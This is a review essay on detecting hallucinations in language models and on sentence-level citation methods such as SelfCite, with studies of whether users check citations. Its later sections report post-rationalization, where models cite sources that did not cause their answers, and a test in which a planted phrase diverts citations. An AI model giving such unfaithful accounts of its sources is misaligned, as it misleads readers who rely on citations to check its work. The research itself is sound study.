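Matys and colleagues reran Lookback Lens on Llama 2 with the classifiers Chuang's team had published. Detectors trained on questions scored 64 and 67 on two sets of summaries, close to the 66 originally reported. But detectors trained on summaries scored only 51 on two sets of questions, and 52 after retraining, so the original result in that direction did not replicate. Detectors trained on CNN/Daily Mail summaries did score 72 on XSum, which fits the success of guided decoding on that dataset.

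A simpler feature transferred better. Matys and colleagues added up each head's attention to the source passage alone and used only some of the heads. This scored 67 and 71 from questions to summaries, and 72 and 66 from summaries to questions. They suspect that Lookback Lens does worse because its ratio also counts the instructions and the question as context, making it sensitive to changes in the prompt. They also described each token by the attention from the following step, because the attention computed while choosing a token cannot depend on that token. Their method differs from Lookback Lens in several ways, so it is hard to tell which change helped most.

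Lookback Lens did much worse on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025). That test used F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. The eight-token version scored 20.5 out of 100 on question answering, 0.6 on describing structured data, and 0 on summaries. Hallucinated tokens were rare, and the detector had learned to call almost everything factual. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the errors, so the attention signal may have been present even where the score was 0. Still, users can't rely on the original method where errors are rare.

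Transfer between unrelated models is harder still. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, compared Llama-2-7B with Mistral-7B, which has the same number of layers and heads. For a hallucinated token, the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions had a correlation of only 0.04. The researchers then tested detectors on each of six models after training them on the other five, using RAGTruth, a benchmark of document-based responses with marked errors. Lookback Lens averaged 51.5 AUROC, or 57.1 after a procedure to match up the heads. Using the model's own token probabilities gave 59.8. Chuang's transfer from 7B to 13B therefore probably depended on the two models being closely related.

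LEMON itself scored 69.4. It is a neural network that tracks attention between individual tokens and is unaffected by the order of heads within a layer. It also uses token probabilities, and scored 65.6 without them. LEMON builds on *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025), which proved that its network could reproduce the lookback ratio as a special case. That earlier network outperformed Lookback Lens on familiar models but did no better than guessing on unseen ones.

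After training only on responses based on documents, LEMON scored 67.7 on questions that other models had answered from memory, which complicates Chuang's case for treating the two types of hallucination separately. Token probabilities alone scored 53.8, so they are unlikely to explain all of LEMON's score. The two types of error seem to leave partly similar traces, even if they need different remedies.

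### What attention-based detection costs

The detector needs attention weights, which commercial services do not normally provide. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) get around this by having a small open model read the document and another model's finished answer, then training a detector on the reader's internal signals. With a 4-billion-parameter reader, this detector beat the best of nine prompted judge models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on two of three benchmarks, although Chuang had expected attention to be more meaningful in the model that wrote the text. Adding attention features to hidden states or output probabilities significantly improved detection in 6 of the 12 combinations of reader and benchmark.

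Volodichev and colleagues also tested a reduced Lookback Lens, which averaged the ratios of at most ten heads. Its AUROC fell to 51 on subject areas it had not been fitted to. This is a harsh test of the original method, because in Chuang's own results, using only ten heads lowered the score from 85.3 to 71.2 when the detector was fitted to questions and tested on summaries.

Standard detectors also need a lot of memory for long documents, because they require the full table of attention weights, whose size grows with the square of the text's length. Fast implementations of attention never store this table. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), an attention-based detector called ReDeEP could not process 14 to 22% of the responses in one benchmark because their contexts were too long. Volodichev and colleagues largely solved this by calculating the required statistics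 without storing the table. For five detectors together, including Lookback Lens, this added 16% to the reader's processing time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. Their program works only on completed answers, so it does not yet reduce the computing resources needed for guided decoding.

Chuang's method also needs one or two thousand labelled examples. Anyone who has labels could instead fine-tune a separate model as a judge, and on current evidence this detects more errors. In tests with *SIRIN* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter judge scored 91.8 to 93.5 AUROC on the three parts of RAGTruth, beating the best detector based on internal signals by 5.5 to 9 points. The judge leaves the weights of the model that writes the answer unchanged, so it is compatible with much of Chuang's case for such methods. However, it requires running a second model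 on every answer.

Guided decoding is also slow, because the model must write several candidates for every piece of text it keeps. Responses took 20 to 30 seconds on the 7B model and 40 to 60 on the 13B one. If all eight candidates are wrong, the detector can only pick the least suspicious. Chuang suggested that adjusting attention directly might be faster, and *COMPASS* (2025) does this by strengthening or weakening heads as the model writes a single response. None of these methods shows a reader which sentence of the document to check, and Chuang turned to citation for that.

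## Citation as grounding that a user can check

No detector catches every error, so readers still have to check everything, as Chuang argues they must even when the error rate is 1%. To make checking quicker, he shifts from asking whether the model used the document to asking which sentences in the document support each statement. He calls this a move from "detecting wrong" to "proving right".

A citation tells the reader where to look but doesn't prove the claim. It can still save the reader a lot of work. The citations in Chuang's experiments average roughly 90 tokens, while his method handles documents of up to 128,000 tokens.

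### How SelfCite scores a citation

Most language models need training to cite well. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues built LongCite, a set of about 45,000 examples with citations written by proprietary models, and fine-tuned smaller models on it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, 2024) instead works with any existing model. It uses a method called context ablation, which deletes random groups of sentences from the context, recomputes the probability of a statement each time, and fits a linear model to estimate how much each sentence contributed. This takes at least 32 runs of the language model.

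Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, combined the two ideas. The model writes its own citations, as in LongCite, and context ablation only scores them. Every sentence in the document has a number, and after each statement the model lists the numbers of the sentences it is citing. Call the statement r, the full context C, the cited sentences E, and the context without them C∖E. The score has two parts:

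necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C∖E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Necessity is high if the statement becomes unlikely once the cited sentences are gone. Sufficiency is high if the statement stays likely, or becomes likelier, when only those sentences remain. When we add the two, the term for the full context cancels:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C∖E)

In Chuang's example, a user asks why cacti have spines, and the model answers from a passage about herbivores and water conservation. The answer has a probability of 0.97 with the full passage, 0.01 without the cited text and 0.98 with the cited text alone. Necessity is ln(0.97/0.01), or about 4.57, and sufficiency is ln(0.98/0.97), or about 0.01. The reward is ln(0.98/0.01), about 4.6. (Chuang's diagram subtracts the plain probabilities instead, which gives 0.97, but the method uses logarithms.)

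Because of the cancellation, computing the reward takes only two runs of the model per candidate citation. The cancellation also means that the reward does little to discourage citing too much. A citation of the entire document has a sufficiency of exactly zero, hardly worse than the 0.01 above, although Chuang presents sufficiency as the guard against citing too much. If the answer also had a probability of 0.01 with no context, citing everything would receive a reward of 4.57. SelfCite therefore needs a separate limit and rejects citations of more than 384 tokens unless they are a single sentence.

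The reward is also a weak signal when the model could have produced the statement anyway, because it had memorised the fact or because the document repeats it elsewhere. If the cactus answer kept a probability of 0.90 without the cited text, the reward for the same correct citation would be only ln(0.98/0.90), or about 0.09. The citation might still score higher than the alternatives, but by so little that chance differences in wording could affect the ranking.

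### Choosing better citations, then training on them

The simplest use of the reward is best-of-N sampling. For each statement, the model generates ten citations, and SelfCite keeps the one with the highest reward. Many of the ten are duplicates, so on average it chooses among about five. In one example, a summary of a government report on privacy drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's original citation left out 302 and wrongly included 305, and its reward was 0.547. SelfCite chose the correct set, which had a reward of 0.578.

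Chuang and his co-workers then trained the model to produce the better citations directly. They took about 2,000 documents and questions from LongCite, had the model answer, and paired each original response with a copy containing the improved citations. They used SimPO, a form of preference training, to make the model more likely to produce the improved response than the original. SimPO doesn't need a second copy of the model for reference, which saves memory on long documents.

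The improved citations tended to be longer, so the model could have learned simply to cite more. To prevent this, the team balanced the lengths, mostly by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations. On HotpotQA, the model scored 64.1 before training, 71.5 after training with balancing, and 60.5 after training without it. When the team used 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, the score fell to 65.9 and the citations grew by half.

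These scores are citation F1, which combines recall (whether the cited text fully supports the statement) with precision (whether each cited passage is relevant). GPT-4o judges both. The table shows averages over the five datasets of LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions and summaries based on long documents.

| System | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted to cite | 19.7 | 100 |
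| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 | 100.8 |
| LongCite-8B, the starting model | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Starting model with best-of-ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Starting model with SimPO | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Starting model with both | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| Anthropic's Citations API, early 2025 | 81.3 | 88.8 |

Longer citations explain part of the gain. On HotpotQA, best-of-ten raised F1 by 4.7 points, but by only 2.3 when a stricter limit kept citations about as long as the starting model's. Length alone is not enough, since always choosing the longest candidate gained only 1 point and lowered precision.

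The comparison between SelfCite and Anthropic's service, which ran on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depends heavily on one dataset. On DuReader, a Chinese question-answering dataset, the service scored 93.2 and SelfCite 80.3, but on the other four datasets SelfCite averaged 78.8 and the service 78.3. MIT CSAIL's announcement of Chuang's talk called the two "comparable", which was fair at the time, but it doesn't show how an 8-billion-parameter model would compare with the commercial systems of late 2026.

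### How much supervision, and whose weights

Chuang and colleagues say on SelfCite's project page that the method works "without a single human label or external model APIs", which is true of the reward. However, the model behind the headline results had already learned to cite from LongCite's data, which proprietary models helped to create. The team also built a version without that data, using ContextCite to produce 11,000 training examples from Llama's own answers and then applying SimPO and best-of-ten. This version scored 71.5, well above prompting but below the supervised starting model's 73.8.

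SelfCite also departs from Chuang's preference for leaving weights unchanged. Its best-of-ten version needs no further training, but it is slow. The starting model took 24.3 seconds per answer on eight A100 processors, while sampling the extra citations took 149 seconds and ranking them another 34. The SimPO model took 26.2 seconds and scored slightly higher than best-of-ten. Training the model once is therefore the better choice for a service that answers many questions. Both versions need access to the model's output probabilities, which providers of closed models may not offer.

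*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, which Chuang wrote with Benjamin Cohen-Wang and Aleksander Madry, uses learned attention coefficients to reduce computation while keeping the model's weights fixed. Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model (2,000 examples with 32 ablations each). After that, finding the influential parts of a new context takes less than half as long as one run, whereas ablation methods need at least 32 runs for similar quality. The researchers measured how well their scores predicted the effect of removing text, not whether a reader would find the cited sentence convincing, so the result does not show that the method could replace SelfCite.

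### Citations leave the answer as it was

Better citations did not make the answers more accurate. GPT-4o, ignoring the citations, scored the starting model's answers at 69.6 for correctness and the SimPO model's at 69.8. Best-of-ten cannot change this score because it replaces only the citations.

Asking for citations can make answers worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 68.9 when it answered normally and 63.3 when it also had to cite. The version of SelfCite without outside supervision raised the second score only to 64.7. LongCite's training seems to avoid the problem, since its model did slightly better than one trained on the same questions without citations.

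Attribution can be used to improve answers. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used their attention scores to find the passages that had most influenced an answer, deleted the rest, and had the model answer again. This improved answers on HotpotQA, where most of the supplied passages are irrelevant.

No citation method corrects a false source. If a news article misreports a company's revenue and the model repeats the figure, SelfCite can give the citation a high reward, and a reader who follows it will find the same figure. The citation still shows where the figure came from, so the reader can decide whether to trust that article.

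### Sources that cause a statement and sources that support it

A contributive citation identifies the text that led the model to write a statement, while a corroborative citation identifies text that supports the statement, whether or not the model used it. For example, a model may use its internal knowledge to write that Paris is the capital of France, then cite a sentence that supports the claim but didn't lead to it. A model may also mistakenly write that revenue grew based on a sentence about falling revenue, which led to the claim but contradicts it.

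A reader checking whether a claim is true needs a source that corroborates it, and it matters little whether the model used that source. But contributive citations, which point to the text the model did use, are more useful when the model is wrong. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and wrongly claims that revenue grew, no sentence in the document supports the claim, so a search for support finds nothing useful. A reader shown the misread sentence would see the mistake immediately.

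SelfCite trains a model to cite text that contributed to its answer, whereas LongBench-Cite measures whether the cited text corroborates the answer. Chuang calls the two objectives "at least partially aligned", and his results support this. When he ran the same SimPO training with a reward from an entailment model, which judges support directly, the resulting model scored 75.0 on LongBench-Cite, compared with 77.9 for SelfCite. On ALCE, a benchmark with citations to longer passages, SelfCite raised citation recall from 62.3 to 71.7 on one set of questions and from 30.5 to 37.1 on another. Training with the entailment reward reached 65.7 and 33.1, even though ALCE uses the same entailment model as its judge.

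Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary citation can support an answer even when the model did not rely on the cited document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, they report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. They use the term post-rationalization for attaching a plausible source to an answer the model already had.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with a stricter control. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from five passages, copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead,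 although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

The citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on web-based questions. The test measures how often a planted phrase can divert a citation. Real documents don't usually contain planted phrases, so Khan and Bhuyan read too much into the test when they summarise the Wikipedia results as one unfaithful citation in seven. The results are still good evidence that the model partly chooses sources by matching words.

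Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited much more faithfully than the original model, and the experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more. They conclude that faithfulness needs a separate reward.

SelfCite's reward would not necessarily guard against the Batman trick. Removing either the Ledger article or the cartoon with the copied words leaves the other in place, so the reward would tend to favour whichever passage makes the sentence more probable by itself. Copied wording can raise that probability without providing any evidence.

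### Citation accuracy in current systems

SelfCite has a simpler task than a system that searches the web or writes a bibliography from memory. It cites numbered sentences in a text the user already has, so it doesn't need to generate titles or web addresses. By contrast, when Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for academic references without giving them any documents, they could confirm the existence of at most 47.5% of any model's references.

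Search largely prevents invented sources, but the sources may still fail to support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports by 14 models and found that the links usually worked and led to relevant pages. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider, and it got worse as the models searched more.

Estimates of the error rate vary with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On a 2026 benchmark drawn from real requests to the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so their results are not directly comparable. Even at 94%, a report with 50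 citations would contain about three that do not support their claims.

### Do people check?

Chuang's argument depends on people using citations to check answers. His experiments did not test this with human readers, and other studies suggest that people check selectively. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?*. Nearly 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. So the 1% argument sets a standard for careful users that very few people meet.

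Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. Hover and click rates for references were below 25% for every system, yet average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study was small, and the students had no personal stake in the answers.

Many users may also have had no link to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from public collections of chatbot conversations. Of the relevant answers, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Exporting the conversations may have removed some links, so the 1.33% figure is probably too low. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. The records do not show clicks or outside searches, so some of the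 other users may have checked answers without saying so.

The best evidence in Chuang's favour is an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues describe. People who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer, though they still sometimes trusted wrong ones. Merely showing sources also made people more confident in their responses. Citations can therefore do harm if they reassure readers who never open them, especially when the citations are unreliable.

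Warren and colleagues' experiment, with 5,151 participants, found that source labels and confidence indicators had only small effects on first impressions of an answer. The effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. But participants saw a sample conversation with source icons, so the experiment tested how sources look more than how useful they are. In separate interviews, users said they preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim because it saved them effort. Sentence-level citations make this display easy to build.

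Even detailed evidence may not change how people use an AI-written answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that compares each claim in such an answer with claims and evidence from the source papers. In a test, 26 researchers trusted the answers less with this tool than with ordinary citations, but they edited the text in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from making much use of the evidence.
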